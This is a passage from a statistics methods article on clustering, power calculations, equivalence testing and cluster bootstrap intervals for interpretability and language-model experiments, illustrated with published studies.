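| A source document | Six passages from one article | Group by document if the claim covers other documents |
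| A template | One sentence frame filled with 30 country names | Group by template if the claim covers other phrasings |
| A paraphrase source | Ten rewordings of one question | Group by the original question |
| A prompt | Eight answers sampled with different random seeds | Average them into one value per prompt |
| A category that the team covered in full | Both answer formats of a benchmark | Don't group; keep the categories in fixed proportions |

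Inputs are often nested at several levels. Suppose the 20 documents come from four websites. If the team drew the documents at random from a large pool, the document is the unit. If the team first chose four sites and then took five documents from each, the site is the unit, and the experiment has four independent observations for any claim about other sites.

MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2023) report in *Testing for the Appropriate Level of Clustering in Linear Regression Models* that, in simulations that ignored clustering, tests at the 5% level rejected a true hypothesis more than half the time, and some intervals were too narrow by a factor of five or more. Clustering too coarsely leaves few clusters, which makes the usual intervals unreliable and reduces power. A common rule of thumb for nested groups is to cluster at the larger level, but they warn that such rules don't always lead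 to the right level.

They propose a test instead. For a simple mean, it multiplies the deviations from the overall mean for each pair of different passages in the same document, adds up the products and divides the sum by its standard deviation. A large value is evidence that passages within documents are correlated.

With the running example's ρ of 0.30, this statistic would be about 5, so the test would rarely miss the correlation. With a ρ of 0.10, it would be about 1.7, close to the one-sided threshold of 1.64, and the test would miss the correlation roughly half the time. The true standard error would still be 22% larger than the naive one at that ρ, so a non-significant result from this test needs the same caution as any other null result.

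MacKinnon and colleagues assume the data come from a process that could produce new clusters indefinitely, and they use the data to judge whether the coarser level matters. Abadie and colleagues object to making that assumption by default, because economists often observe every cluster they care about, such as all the American states. The assumption looks reasonable for claims about text in general, so both approaches lead to clustering by document when the team sampled documents.

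### Inputs that draw on several documents

Grouping inputs by document is harder when one input uses several documents. *ChainCheck* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell when a set of passages no longer supports the answer to a question because one link in the chain of facts has changed. Each question needs at least two documents, and the same document can be used in several questions.

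Han and colleagues linked any two records (a record is one question with its passages) that shared a document, and treated each connected set of records as one cluster. If record A shares a document with B, and B shares a different document with C, all three belong to the same cluster even though A and C share no document. To build the clusters, a program starts with each record in its own group, then goes through the documents and merges all the groups that contain each one.

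Their main statistic, chain selectivity, measures how much more strongly a model's scores respond to a broken chain than to an edit that leaves the chain intact. On records from the MuSiQue benchmark, treating the records as independent gave an interval of [0.025, 0.262] for their reference model, which excluded zero and met the criterion they had set in advance. However, the 220 records formed only 52 clusters. Resampling whole clusters rather than single records gave an interval of [−0.089, 0.341], which includes zero.

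The clusters were also very uneven in size, with 18% of the records in the largest, so Han and colleagues calculated an effective number of clusters. This is the square of the total number of records divided by the sum of the squared cluster sizes. Twenty clusters of equal size would have an effective number of 20, and the 52 MuSiQue clusters had one of 18.2. On a second benchmark, 2WikiMultiHopQA, 436 records formed 30 clusters, but one cluster held 76% of the records, so the effective number was below two.

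They did not take the wider MuSiQue interval as a refutation because they required at least 20 effective clusters before treating a clustered interval as informative, though they chose that threshold after their first clustered run. They built a new set of 2,276 pairs from a third benchmark, HotpotQA, in which no two pairs shared a document. Selectivity there was 0.018, with an interval of [−0.007, 0.042], so the earlier pattern did not replicate. Because the benchmark also changed, this doesn't prove that the MuSiQue result was a counting error, but it suggests that the unclustered interval gave too much confidence.

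The new set excluded documents that many questions reuse, so it may not represent the benchmark as a whole.

Joining connected records can also leave too few clusters. When Han and colleagues linked the MuSiQue records by passage title, the effective number of clusters fell from 18.2 to 2.03. A single very common link can merge almost all the records into one cluster, which makes a useful interval impossible. Researchers could then remove the few inputs that connect large groups, if they do so before seeing the results and report which ones they removed.

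A simple labeling error can make the count of independent inputs wrong. An early version of *ChainCheck* took the group label from the start of each example's identifier, which encoded the number of reasoning steps rather than the source document. The software raised no error, and the data splits failed to keep related examples together. The correct labels gave 18,534 groups instead of 120. Checking by hand that the members of a few groups share a document would catch this mistake.

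### Crossed groupings

Some groupings overlap without being nested. Suppose a team asks the same six template questions about each of 20 documents, which again makes 120 inputs. Each input shares its document with five others and its template with 19 others. Putting all connected inputs in the same cluster would leave only one cluster, because every document uses every template.

The usual solution is to give each grouping its own share of the variance. The paired difference becomes the sum of an overall effect, a document part, a template part and a remainder, and the variance of the mean becomes

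σ²(document)/20 + σ²(template)/6 + σ²(remainder)/120

Suppose documents account for 30% of the variance, as in the running example, and templates for only 5%. The standard error is then 0.034, compared with 0.029 when templates account for none of it. Even a small share matters when it is averaged over only six templates. If the claim covers only those six templates, the standard error doesn't need the template term.

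Benito-Santos and colleagues recommend linear mixed-effects models for data like these. These models estimate the shares and the overall effect together, and they can handle nested, crossed or unequal groups.

In Clark's problem, participants and words are crossed, because the same participants usually respond to the same words. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated the standard tests of the time, which allowed for chance in the choice of participants or of words, but not both. In extreme cases, the false-positive rate was at least ten times the intended rate. Tests that allowed for both were very conservative when words differed little or when participants responded to the treatment in much the same way. A conservative test gives a wider interval than necessary, which is the safer error for a null claim but reduces power.

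### Models and training seeds

Inputs also share the model that processes them. More documents can give a more precise estimate of an ablation's effect on one trained model, but they give no information about its effect on another. If the claim is about a type of model, the independent unit is the trained model, and an experiment on one trained model has a sample size of one however many documents it uses.

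Benito-Santos and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Reimers and Gurevych in which changing only the random seed used to train an architecture produced significant differences in performance. For two leading systems of the time that recognised names in text, a lucky seed raised the score by about one point, enough to make a mediocre system look like a leading one.

*ChainCheck* trained most of its systems with three seeds, but to compute its pre-specified intervals, it averaged each record's outcome over the seeds and then resampled the records. Han and colleagues point out that these intervals leave out the variation between seeds. The intervals therefore apply only to the three trained copies of each system, and not to a copy trained with a new seed.

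Different models may not be independent either. Benito-Santos and colleagues compared nine models from three architectures and treated the models as nested within architectures, because two versions of BERT have more in common than BERT and RoBERTa do. Interpretability researchers face the same issue when they report a null result on several sizes of one model family, because these models often share training data and design. A null result on four such models is stronger evidence than a null on one, but weaker than a null on four unrelated models.

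## Computing the minimum detectable effect and sizing the experiment

In the running example, the standard error of the mean paired difference is 0.029 if the claim covers documents beyond the 20 tested. This standard error determines the smallest effect the experiment can reliably detect. A team can estimate the standard error before running the experiment because it depends only on the spread of the paired differences, their correlation within documents, and the numbers of documents and passages.

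### Where the formula comes from

If we repeated the experiment many times with new documents, the estimated effects would form a bell curve whose standard deviation is the standard error. If the ablation has no effect, the curve is centred at zero, and only 5% of the estimates fall more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. A two-sided test at the 5% level therefore uses 1.96 standard errors as its threshold.

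If the ablation does have an effect, the curve has the same width, but its centre is at the true effect. Power is the share of this second curve that lies beyond the threshold. When the true effect is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the threshold cuts the second curve in half and the power is only 50%. To reach 80%, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors out, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. So for 5% significance and 80% power:

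MDE = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.80 × standard error

For 90% power, the factor is 3.24. A stricter significance level also raises it. If the team tested ten directions and divided the 5% significance level among them, the threshold would be 2.81 standard errors and the factor for 80% power would be 3.65.

When inputs come in groups, the standard error has to include the design effect:

MDE = 2.80 σ √((1 + (m − 1)ρ)/(Gm))

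For the running example, this gives a minimum detectable effect of 0.081. A team that ignored the clustering would get 0.051, almost exactly its margin of 0.05, so it would think the experiment was just large enough. It would calculate a 78% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05, when the real chance is about 41%.

The factor 2.80 assumes the standard error is known, but the team has to estimate it from 20 document averages. The t distribution allows for this extra uncertainty. With G − 1 = 19 degrees of freedom, the two values become 2.09 and 0.86, the factor becomes 2.95, and the MDE rises to 0.085. The factor is larger for smaller experiments, at 3.08 with 12 documents and 3.72 with five.

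The formula also gives the sample size needed to detect a chosen effect. This is (2.80 σ/MDE)² for independent inputs, multiplied by the design effect if the inputs are clustered. For example, Miller supposes that the paired differences between two models have a variance of 1/9, or a σ of 0.33. Detecting a difference of three percentage points then takes about 969 independent questions, so Miller suggests that new benchmarks should contain at least 1,000.

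If the outcomes with and without the intervention have equal variance and a correlation of r, the variance of their difference is 2(1 − r) times the variance of either outcome. An ablation that changes little leaves r close to 1, so pairing removes most of the variation between easy and hard passages without requiring a larger sample. Using the standard deviation of the raw probabilities in place of σ would usually overestimate the sample size needed.

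### More passages or more documents

Increasing the sample from 120 to 240 passages would lower the MDE from 0.081 to 0.075 if the team took twelve passages from each of the same 20 documents, and to 0.057 if it took six from each of 40 documents.

The effective sample size cannot exceed G/ρ, so the MDE with 20 documents cannot fall below 2.80 σ √(ρ/G), or 0.069. Sampling more passages from those documents would therefore never give the team 80% power to detect an effect of 0.05.

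### Sizing the experiment for a null result

The usual power calculation gives the probability that the experiment would detect an effect if one exists. A team that expects no effect and wants to certify its absence needs a different calculation.

An equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, each usually at the 5% level. One has to reject an effect of +δ or more, and the other an effect of −δ or less. To pass both, the estimate has to lie between −δ and +δ, at least 1.645 standard errors from each. If the true effect is zero, 80% of estimates fall within 1.28 standard errors of zero. For 80% power, δ therefore has to be at least 1.645 + 1.28 = 2.93 standard errors, so the standard error can be at most δ/2.93.

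In the running example that limit is 0.017, and meeting it requires 58 documents with six passages each, or 59 if the calculation uses t values. With only 20 documents, the team would certify a true effect of zero about 7% of the time, even if it ran the experiment perfectly on a direction that does nothing.

A common shortcut is to choose a sample size that makes the MDE equal to the margin. That takes 53 documents, but an experiment of that size has only a 75% chance of certifying a true zero. The shortfall in sample size is small here because the factors 2.80 and 2.93 happen to be close. It grows if the team requires the 95% interval to fit inside the margin, instead of the 90% interval that corresponds to the two one-sided tests. That requirement raises the factor to 3.24 and the number of documents to 71.

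Assuming a true effect of exactly zero is also optimistic, since most ablations probably change something. With 58 documents, the chance of certification falls to 73% if the true effect is 0.01 and to 54% if it is 0.02. Both effects are well inside the margin, so certifying them would be correct. Restoring 80% power for a true effect of 0.02 takes 115 documents. A team that expects a small but real effect should size the experiment for that effect, or choose a wider margin if one is defensible.

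Sometimes the number of documents is fixed, for example because only so many suitable court judgments exist, and the team has to work out the number of passages per document instead. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, a medical methods paper, covers the same problem for trials with a limited number of clinics. It notes that clustering no longer inflates the required sample by a simple factor, because the inflation depends on how many subjects the trial would have needed if they were independent.

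For the running example, the table lists designs that would certify a true zero 80% of the time.

| Documents | Passages per document | Total passages |
|---|---|---|
| 138 | 1 | 138 |
| 58 | 6 | 348 |
| 50 | 11 | 550 |
| 45 | 25 | 1,125 |
| 42 | 108 | 4,536 |
| 41 or fewer | no number is enough | – |

The minimum in the last row is ρ times the number of independent inputs required, which here is 0.30 × 137, or about 41. *Optimal design of cluster randomized trials allowing unequal allocation of clusters* derives a similar minimum for trials that compare two groups. Designs near the minimum are rarely practical, because few documents contain 108 distinct passages and a slightly higher ρ would make the design impossible.

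### Dividing a budget between documents and passages

The first row of the table needs the fewest passages but the most documents. Whether it takes the least time and money depends on how much each document and each passage requires. A new document may need a licence, a suitability check and some reading by a person, while another passage from a document already obtained may need only a label and two model runs.

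Let a document cost c₁ and each passage c₂, so that an experiment costs G(c₁ + c₂m). For a fixed budget, the variance of the mean is proportional to

(c₁ + c₂m) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

Multiplying this out leaves two terms that depend on m. One, c₂ρm, grows with the number of passages because the budget then covers fewer documents. The other, c₁(1 − ρ)/m, shrinks because each document's average becomes more precise. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, which gives the best number of passages per document:

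m = √((c₁/c₂) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

*Optimal Sample Size Calculation in Cost-Effectiveness Longitudinal Cluster Randomized Trials* (2026) gives a more general version of this result for medical trials that measure each cluster over several periods. With a single period, the general version reduces to the same expression.

If a document costs ten times as much as a passage, and ρ is 0.30, the best number of passages per document is √(10 × 0.7/0.3), or about 5. The running example uses six passages from each of 20 documents, which costs as much as 320 passages and gives an MDE of 0.081. Spending about the same amount on five passages from each of 21 documents gives the same MDE. The MDE changes fairly little near the best number, so a rough guess at the costs is good enough. Extreme designs give a larger MDE for about the same money: 0.104 with one passage from each of 29 documents, and 0.102 with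 22 passages from each of 10 documents.

When adding a document takes no more effort than adding a passage, the formula gives 1.5 passages per document. This probably applies to many interpretability experiments, because large public text collections make it easy to add documents. Taking only one passage from each document also removes the need to estimate ρ.

The formula assumes that every document costs the same. *Optimal allocation of subjects in a cluster randomized trial* (2018) notes that most earlier work shares this assumption, and describes sampling more from the cheaper clusters as reasonable. But unequal numbers of passages per document raise the design effect, so the saving has to outweigh that increase.

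### What repeated generations can reduce

In the running example, the team reads the probability of the correct answer directly from the model's output. Running the same passage again would give the same probability, apart from small numerical differences, so repeated runs would not improve the estimate.

Many experiments have to score answers that the model generates, and these scores vary from one generation to the next, even on the same input. This variance adds to the variance between documents and between passages. Averaging K generations per input divides the variance between generations by K and leaves the other two unchanged.

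Miller works through a case with 198 questions and two models whose answers are either right or wrong. The models' chances of answering a question correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. With one answer per question from each model, the MDE is 13.2 percentage points. With ten answers, it is 7.5 points. By the same formula, unlimited answers would lower it only to about 6.6 points, because the rest of the error comes from the choice of questions.

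Adding questions would usually give the same improvement with fewer answers. Reaching 7.5 points with one answer per question takes about 610 questions, so about 610 answers from each model instead of 1,980. Generating several answers per question makes sense mainly when new questions are scarce or hard to produce, as they often are when people write matched prompts by hand.

When answers are short enough, reading their probabilities removes the generation noise. Suppose the team in the running example had instead sampled one answer per passage in each condition and scored it right or wrong. If this added a variance of 1/6 per answer, as in Miller's case, the MDE would be 0.168 instead of 0.081. Sampling ten answers per passage in each condition would reduce it to 0.093, which is still higher than the 0.081 from reading the probability once.

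Sampling temperature controls how much a model's answers vary. Miller advises against lowering it to remove noise unless the low temperature is itself of interest. At temperature zero, a model that would have answered a question correctly 60% of the time always answers it correctly, and one that would have been correct 40% of the time always fails. In Miller's example with two possible answers, this rounding triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the questions cannot reduce that variance. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score.

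Runs of the untouched model are worth keeping because they can serve as a baseline for every later intervention on the same inputs. In its audit of self-improvement, *Phantom Gains* tested whether a model could, after training, solve mathematics problems it had never solved before. With one baseline evaluation of 128 answers per problem, the trained model needed at least seven correct answers out of 128 for the test to detect an improvement. Pooling eleven baseline evaluations, which the study already had from its other comparisons, reduced that minimum to two.

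A more precise baseline doesn't add documents, so it helps most when the uncertainty comes from generation. Sharing a baseline across interventions also makes their estimated effects correlated.

### Planning with an uncertain σ

Every calculation so far assumes σ and ρ are known. In practice they come from a pilot or an earlier experiment, and a small pilot gives poor estimates of both.

Miller recommends drawing whole clusters for a pilot, because single passages drawn at random contain little information about how similar passages from the same document are. If the main experiment will use the same number of passages per document, the team doesn't need separate estimates of σ and ρ. It can divide the standard deviation of the document averages (0.129 in the running example) by √G to get the standard error.

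With 20 documents and roughly normal averages, the 95% interval for that standard deviation runs from 24% below the estimate to 46% above it. At the upper limit, the MDE of the running example would be 0.118 instead of 0.081. Certifying a null would take 122 documents instead of 58, because the required number grows with the square of the standard deviation.

Planning for the upper limit requires many documents, while planning for the estimate itself leaves roughly an even chance of having too little power. An intermediate choice is the one-sided 80% upper confidence limit for the standard deviation, which is about 18% above the estimate here and leads to 80 documents.

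*Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* covers medical trials in which only some patients are treated in groups. It sets plausible ranges for the variances and the intraclass correlation, then designs for the largest values in those ranges, so the sample is large enough whenever the true values fall within them. This cautious approach seems a good default for a null claim, since an experiment that is too small will not settle the question and the team may have no documents left to extend it.

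The team could also start with a moderate sample, re-estimate the spread of the paired differences partway through and adjust the final size. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* describes such internal pilots but warns that nobody has established when an interim estimate of the intraclass correlation becomes stable enough to use. A team that does this should look only at the spread, not the mean. Adding documents because the mean is not yet close enough to zero would bias the result towards a null.

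### Simulating power when the formula is unreliable

The formula works well for a mean of paired differences when none of the differences are extreme. It can fail when the outcome is a ratio of two estimated effects or a rate close to 0% or 100%, when a few inputs produce most of the variation, or when there are very few clusters. In those cases, the team can estimate power by simulation with inserted effects, as Zhang and Yao did for their brain recordings.

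*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* shows how this works on a difficult outcome. Teams of AI agents traded in prediction markets, and each agent had only part of the information. The outcome was the log error of the final price, which is near zero when the price strongly favors the correct answer, 0.69 when the price is at 50%, and above 30 when the price is almost entirely on the wrong answer. A few of these large errors dominated the average and raised the standard deviation to 11.8. The 12 agent teams were the clusters.

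For each treatment, the simulation kept the experiment's design and added an effect of a chosen size. It then created new outcomes by resampling the variation in two parts, a shift shared by a whole team and a deviation for each market. This preserved the correlation within teams and the skew of the errors. To find the MDE, the study ran its own significance test on 1,000 artificial data sets for each effect size.

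The table compares these simulated values with 2.80 times the clustered standard errors in the same paper, all in units of log error.

| Treatment | Standard error | 2.80 × standard error | Simulated MDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowing agents to post comments | 0.319 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Six rounds of trading instead of three | 1.172 | 3.28 | 2.03 |
| Prompting agents to be strategic | 0.292 | 0.82 | 1.38 |
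| Starting price close to the truth | 0.120 | 0.34 | more than 1.2 |

The formula's estimate is close for comments, too large for the length of trading, and much too small for the last two rows. A standard error estimated from 12 clusters is unreliable, which may explain part of the disagreement. Anyone who used the formula for the starting price would have claimed to rule out effects less than a third as large as the smallest one the experiment might have detected.

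The simulation also included an effect of zero, for which the test gave false positives between 4% and 7% of the time, close to the intended 5%. This check matters because a test with too many false positives will seem to have high power.

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) simulated 400 data sets per setting to plan a test of whether the benefit of extra agents declines linearly. With a simple version of the predictor and 18 combinations of conditions, the test detected a slope of −0.20 in 99% of the simulated data sets, but it also detected a negative slope in 20% of the data sets that had none. A version that left out one domain at a time had 74% power at a slope of −0.20 and 94% at −0.30. The paper takes a null result from this version to mean that the slope is shallower than −0.20, which is slightly generous because 74% power is below the usual 80%.

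A team with pilot data can do the same for an ablation experiment. It subtracts the overall mean from the paired differences, draws whole documents with replacement until it has the planned number, adds a chosen effect to every difference and runs the planned analysis. For a null claim, the two most useful effects to add are zero and the margin. Adding zero gives the chance of certifying a true null. Adding an effect equal to the margin should result in a certified null no more than 5% of the time. With 1,000 repetitions, an estimated power of 80% is accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points.

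That accuracy reflects only the number of repetitions. A simulation based on a 20-document pilot relies on the pilot's uncertain estimate of σ and omits any variation the team didn't include. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* notes that its simulation included only the noise between tasks.

Ready-made software may not cover the clustered case. The *evalci* paper (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library for comparing language models that calculates power by formula or simulation. The simulation has a correlation setting, ρ, which is the share of items on which common difficulty links two models' results. Chandrahas calls ρ only indicative. Entering an intraclass correlation there would give a wrong answer, because ρ doesn't describe the resemblance between passages from one document.

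An MDE can be small simply because the outcome had little room to improve, so *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* compares each MDE with the largest possible improvement. In the two easier types of market, the median log error was already zero, and its MDE was tiny because no treatment could have improved it. In the second-hardest type, the median error was 0.28 and the MDE for strategic prompting was 0.38, so the design could not have reliably detected even a change to perfect accuracy. In the hardest type, the median error was 0.69 and the MDE was 0.36. The paper treated the null result for the typical market as informative only in this hardest type.

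### When not to run the experiment

Sometimes a power calculation shows that no affordable sample would answer the question. It is better to learn this before spending money on the experiment, and the data needed for the calculation often already exist.

Reblitz-Richardson faced this choice after the confusing refusal results on Llama-3.1-8B. The obvious next step was to repeat the experiment with more prompt pairs. The program had saved the result for every pair, so calculating how precision would change with sample size took an afternoon and no new model runs.

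The interval for the comparison of ratios ran from −2.3 to 4.9. If its width were inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, reducing it to 0.5 would take about 200 times as many pairs. That estimate assumes that the ratio behaves like an average, but the denominator was close to zero because refusal was already near its ceiling. More pairs of the same kind would have measured the denominator more precisely without making the ratio more useful.

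Reblitz-Richardson cancelled the repeat and identified the reverse test, which removes harmful content, as the informative one. The paper's general rule is that if no feasible sample size would settle the question, the problem lies in the measurement.

An underpowered comparison can still be worth including when the experiment has another purpose. The same program later increased its sample on OLMo-3 from 23 pairs to 42. Its power table had predicted that one secondary comparison would remain unresolved at that size, and it did (estimate 0.21, interval −0.07 to 0.39). The larger sample was still justified because it made the primary measurement about a third more precise. The prediction had also made clear in advance that an unresolved secondary result would not be evidence of no difference.

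*Phantom Gains* left out one arm of its study because it would have had too little power. The paper compared two methods of self-training by counting the problems a model learned to solve and those it lost. Only problems that the model solves about half the time are likely to change in either direction, so most problems on an ordinary benchmark contribute nothing to the comparison. Even on a set of problems chosen to be borderline, there was only about one change for every five problems.

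A pilot with 112 problems produced 24 changes, of which losses made up 41.7% for one method and 54.2% for the other. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% power takes about 249 changes per method, so the main comparison used 1,163 problems, which produced 255 changes for one method and 233 for the other. For a second model, the budget allowed only 300 to 400 problems, which would have produced 60 to 90 changes. According to the paper, this comparison was not run because a null result would have been uninformative and a positive one unreliable.

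That decision seems right, but the figure of 249 comes from the difference observed in the pilot, and 24 changes are far too few to estimate a difference. In the main comparison, the order of the two methods reversed, with losses at 41.6% and 37.8%, and the difference was not significant. Detecting a difference of that size would take about 2,600 changes per method. A margin fixed in advance is a better basis for choosing a sample size because it doesn't depend on chance variation in a small pilot.

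## Computing a cluster bootstrap interval

The standard error formulas above apply to a mean of paired differences. Many interpretability results are more complicated, such as a ratio of two effects, a probe's accuracy or a product of regression coefficients, and often have no reliable standard error formula. The cluster bootstrap doesn't need one. It treats the sampled documents as a stand-in for the population, draws new samples from them, and measures how much the estimate varies across those samples.

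For the running example, the procedure is:

1. Draw 20 documents at random from the 20 in the sample, with replacement. Some documents will come up several times and others not at all.
2. Take all six passages of each drawn document, and both measurements of each passage (with and without the ablation). Include a document twice if it came up twice.
3. Recompute the whole estimate on this new sample.
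4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 about 10,000 times and save each estimate.
5. Sort the saved estimates. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2023), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, call this the pairs cluster bootstrap and suggest 9,999 repetitions or more. With 9,999, the 2.5th percentile is exactly the 250th smallest estimate. Each time the team reran the program, the ends of the running example's interval would typically shift by about 0.002 with 1,000 repetitions and by less than 0.001 with 10,000.

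### Why the documents stay whole

When the team draws whole documents, each document contributes 0, 6, 12 or more passages to a repetition, with a standard deviation of 5.8. The features its passages share enter or leave the sample together, as they would if the team had collected new documents. Drawing 120 single passages instead would take about six from every document each time, with a standard deviation of 2.4. Each document would then have nearly the same influence in every repetition, and the estimates would barely reflect how results could vary if the team had sampled other documents.

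In the running example, resampling single passages would give a standard error of about 0.018 and a 95% interval of roughly [−0.026, 0.046], which fits inside the margin of 0.05 and would support a null claim. The correct method, resampling whole documents, gives a standard error of about 0.028 and an interval whose upper end is above 0.06, which does not support a null claim.

The program also has to draw each passage's ablated and untouched results together. If it drew them separately, it would compare easy passages in one condition with hard passages in the other, and the interval would be much too wide.

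### Six documents by hand

Suppose a smaller experiment has six documents of equal length, with mean differences of 0.09, −0.03, 0.04, 0.00, −0.05 and 0.01. Their mean is 0.010. If the first draw picks documents 1, 1, 3, 4, 6 and 2, the new estimate is

(0.09 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.00 + 0.01 − 0.03)/6 = 0.033

Document 1 counts twice and document 5 is missing, so the estimate is higher than the original. Another draw might pick document 5 twice and leave out document 1.

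Six documents allow 6⁶ = 46,656 equally likely draws, so a computer can enumerate them all instead of sampling. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are −0.025 and 0.048. This interval barely fits within the margin of 0.05, and it is too narrow because there are so few documents. The ordinary t interval for the same six averages is [−0.043, 0.063].

### Weighting by input or by document

When every document has the same number of passages, averaging over passages gives the same result as averaging over documents. When the numbers differ, the average over passages estimates the effect on a passage picked from the pooled text, so long documents count for more. The average over documents estimates the effect on a document, whatever its length.

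Suppose document 1 in the small example supplied 20 passages and the other five supplied four each. The average over documents would still be 0.010, but the average over passages would be 0.042. A team should therefore choose the weighting that matches its claim before it sees the results. "The ablation rarely matters in legal text" is probably about passages, while "the ablation rarely matters for a court judgment" is about documents.

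Weighting by passage also makes the bootstrap less reliable here, because the number of passages per draw varies from 24 to 120. Document 1 is absent from a third of the draws, and those estimates lie around −0.006. The estimates lie around 0.042 when it appears once and around 0.063 when it appears twice, so a histogram of all the estimates would show separate peaks. MacKinnon and colleagues advise checking this histogram, since a distribution with more than one peak is probably a poor approximation to the real sampling distribution.

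The same choice arises at higher levels. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) reports an average over its four models that weights each model equally, so a model with more usable data does not count for more.

### Percentile, bias-corrected and bootstrap-t intervals

Percentile intervals are the easiest to compute and explain, but they are too narrow in small samples, where people tend to use them, and they adjust too little for skewed data (*What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, 2014). In one of that paper's examples, an interval with correct coverage would extend 1.13 standard errors below the estimate and 2.75 above it, while the percentile interval extends 1.43 below and 1.81 above.

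The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval uses the same 10,000 estimates but adjusts the percentiles for bias and skewness. The bias correction depends on the share of bootstrap estimates below the original estimate, which would be about half without bias. The skewness correction is calculated by leaving out one document at a time and recomputing the estimate. Leaving out one passage at a time would ignore the clustering. For the six documents, BCa uses roughly the 3rd and 98th percentiles, so both ends move up slightly.

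The bootstrap-t interval takes more work. Each repetition computes a t-statistic, which is the new estimate minus the original one, divided by the new sample's own standard error. For the draw above, this is (0.033 − 0.010)/0.020, or about 1.16. The program then replaces the usual t values with the percentiles of these statistics:

[estimate − SE × t*(97.5%), estimate − SE × t*(2.5%)]

SE is the clustered standard error of the original sample. The numerator subtracts the original estimate, not zero, because the original sample stands in for the population in the bootstrap. This interval accounts for uncertainty in the standard error, which percentile intervals ignore. It is a good choice for a mean, but awkward for estimates that have no standard error formula.

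A simpler option uses the standard deviation of the bootstrap estimates as the standard error and multiplies it by a t value with G − 1 degrees of freedom to get the interval's half-width. For the six documents, the interval is [−0.038, 0.058].

All of these methods can fail when the outcome is a rate close to 0% or 100%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) simulated percentile intervals for a classifier's accuracy. When the true accuracy was at least 80% and there were fewer than 50 observations, the intervals' coverage was erratic and below the nominal level. BCa did better, but the paper recommends adding one artificial success and one artificial failure to the data instead, which gave narrower intervals.

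This problem is often worst for null results. In the GPT-OSS test with no events in 7 trials, every resample would also contain seven zeros, so the bootstrap interval would be [0, 0], while the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 43%.

### Which levels to resample

Drawing only documents is a better default than also drawing passages with replacement inside each one. Some programs draw at both levels, which counts the variation between passages twice, because each document's average already contains the chance variation of its six passages. In the running example, the standard error is 0.029 from the formula, 0.028 from drawing only documents, and 0.031 from drawing at both levels. Drawing at both levels makes the interval too wide, which is the safer direction of error for a null claim, but the error grows when documents differ little from each other.

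If the claim covers only the 20 documents tested, the team should do the reverse, keeping all 20 and drawing passages within each.

When each observation belongs to two crossed groupings, the bootstrap needs a separate draw for each grouping. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) steered models from calling one software tool towards calling another. It paired each of 15 requests with 14 of 15 target tools, giving 210 pairs, with each tool as the target in 14. The paper ran one bootstrap that resampled whole requests and another that resampled both requests and target tools, with 10,000 resamples each. In a two-way bootstrap of this kind, a pair counts six times if its request is drawn twice and its target three times.

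Resampling whole requests instead of single pairs barely changed that paper's intervals. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* also used a cluster bootstrap as a check, and in all 24 comparisons the check and the main analysis agreed on whether the interval included zero. That study had 1,532 pairs in 1,392 groups, so there was little clustering. In either case, a team can only know that clustering makes little difference by running the clustered bootstrap.

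### A published example

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied why a model sometimes declines to answer a multiple-choice question. They steered Gemma 3 27B towards high or low confidence on 500 questions, using four steering strengths in each direction. The share of questions the model declined fell from 66.5% to 7.0% between the two extremes.

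They wanted to know how much of this effect came from a shift of probability away from the "decline" option and towards the real answers. They estimated this by multiplying two regression coefficients. One measures how much steering shifts the probability (0.11), and the other how much that shift changes the log-odds of declining (−5.15). A product like this can have a skewed distribution, so a symmetric interval may not suit it.

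The clusters here are questions instead of documents. Each of 1,000 repetitions drew questions with replacement, kept the results of every steering condition for each drawn question, refitted the regressions and multiplied the new coefficients. The indirect effect was −0.55, with a 95% interval of [−0.65, −0.47].

The steering direction came from 50 trials on separate questions and stayed fixed across resamples, so the interval reflects the choice of test questions but not of those 50 trials. The estimate for a second pathway, through a change in the model's rule for declining, depended on two fitted curves. The published procedure describes re-estimating the regression coefficients but doesn't mention refitting these curves. If the curves also stayed fixed, that pathway's interval of [−0.24, −0.19] is probably somewhat too narrow.

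### What to repeat inside the loop

Any step that used the sampled documents belongs inside the loop. This includes fitting a probe, choosing the best layer, setting a threshold and dividing by a baseline. A step can stay outside if the team fixed it in advance or carried it out on other documents.

*Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) follows this rule for a composite score built from several measures. Each repetition draws one sample, recomputes every measure on it and combines them again. Bootstrapping each measure separately would lose the correlations between them. To measure how promptly a model starts and stops representing a concept on request, the study finds the start and stop points again in every repetition.

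A bootstrap that does not refit the probe on each resample can make a test unreliable. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) introduces a test for whether a model's training data contained a benchmark. Probes are trained to separate the benchmark's items from comparable items that the model has not seen, and the test is based on how probe accuracy changes across layers. On simulated data with no contamination, where the false-positive rate should be 5%, a bootstrap over items that held the fitted probe fixed had rates of 3.0% to 8.7%, depending on the setting. A permutation test, which shuffles the labels and refits the probe each time, had rates of 2.0% to 2.5%.

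According to Braun, the item bootstrap misses the variance from fitting the probe, because a different sample of items would have produced a different probe. This is very plausible, but the simulations support it only weakly. Braun reports 40 to 60 simulated data sets per setting, so the estimated rate has a standard error of about 0.03 when the true rate is 0.05. The two tests also differ in more than the refitting, and the permutation test was too conservative, which reduces its power.

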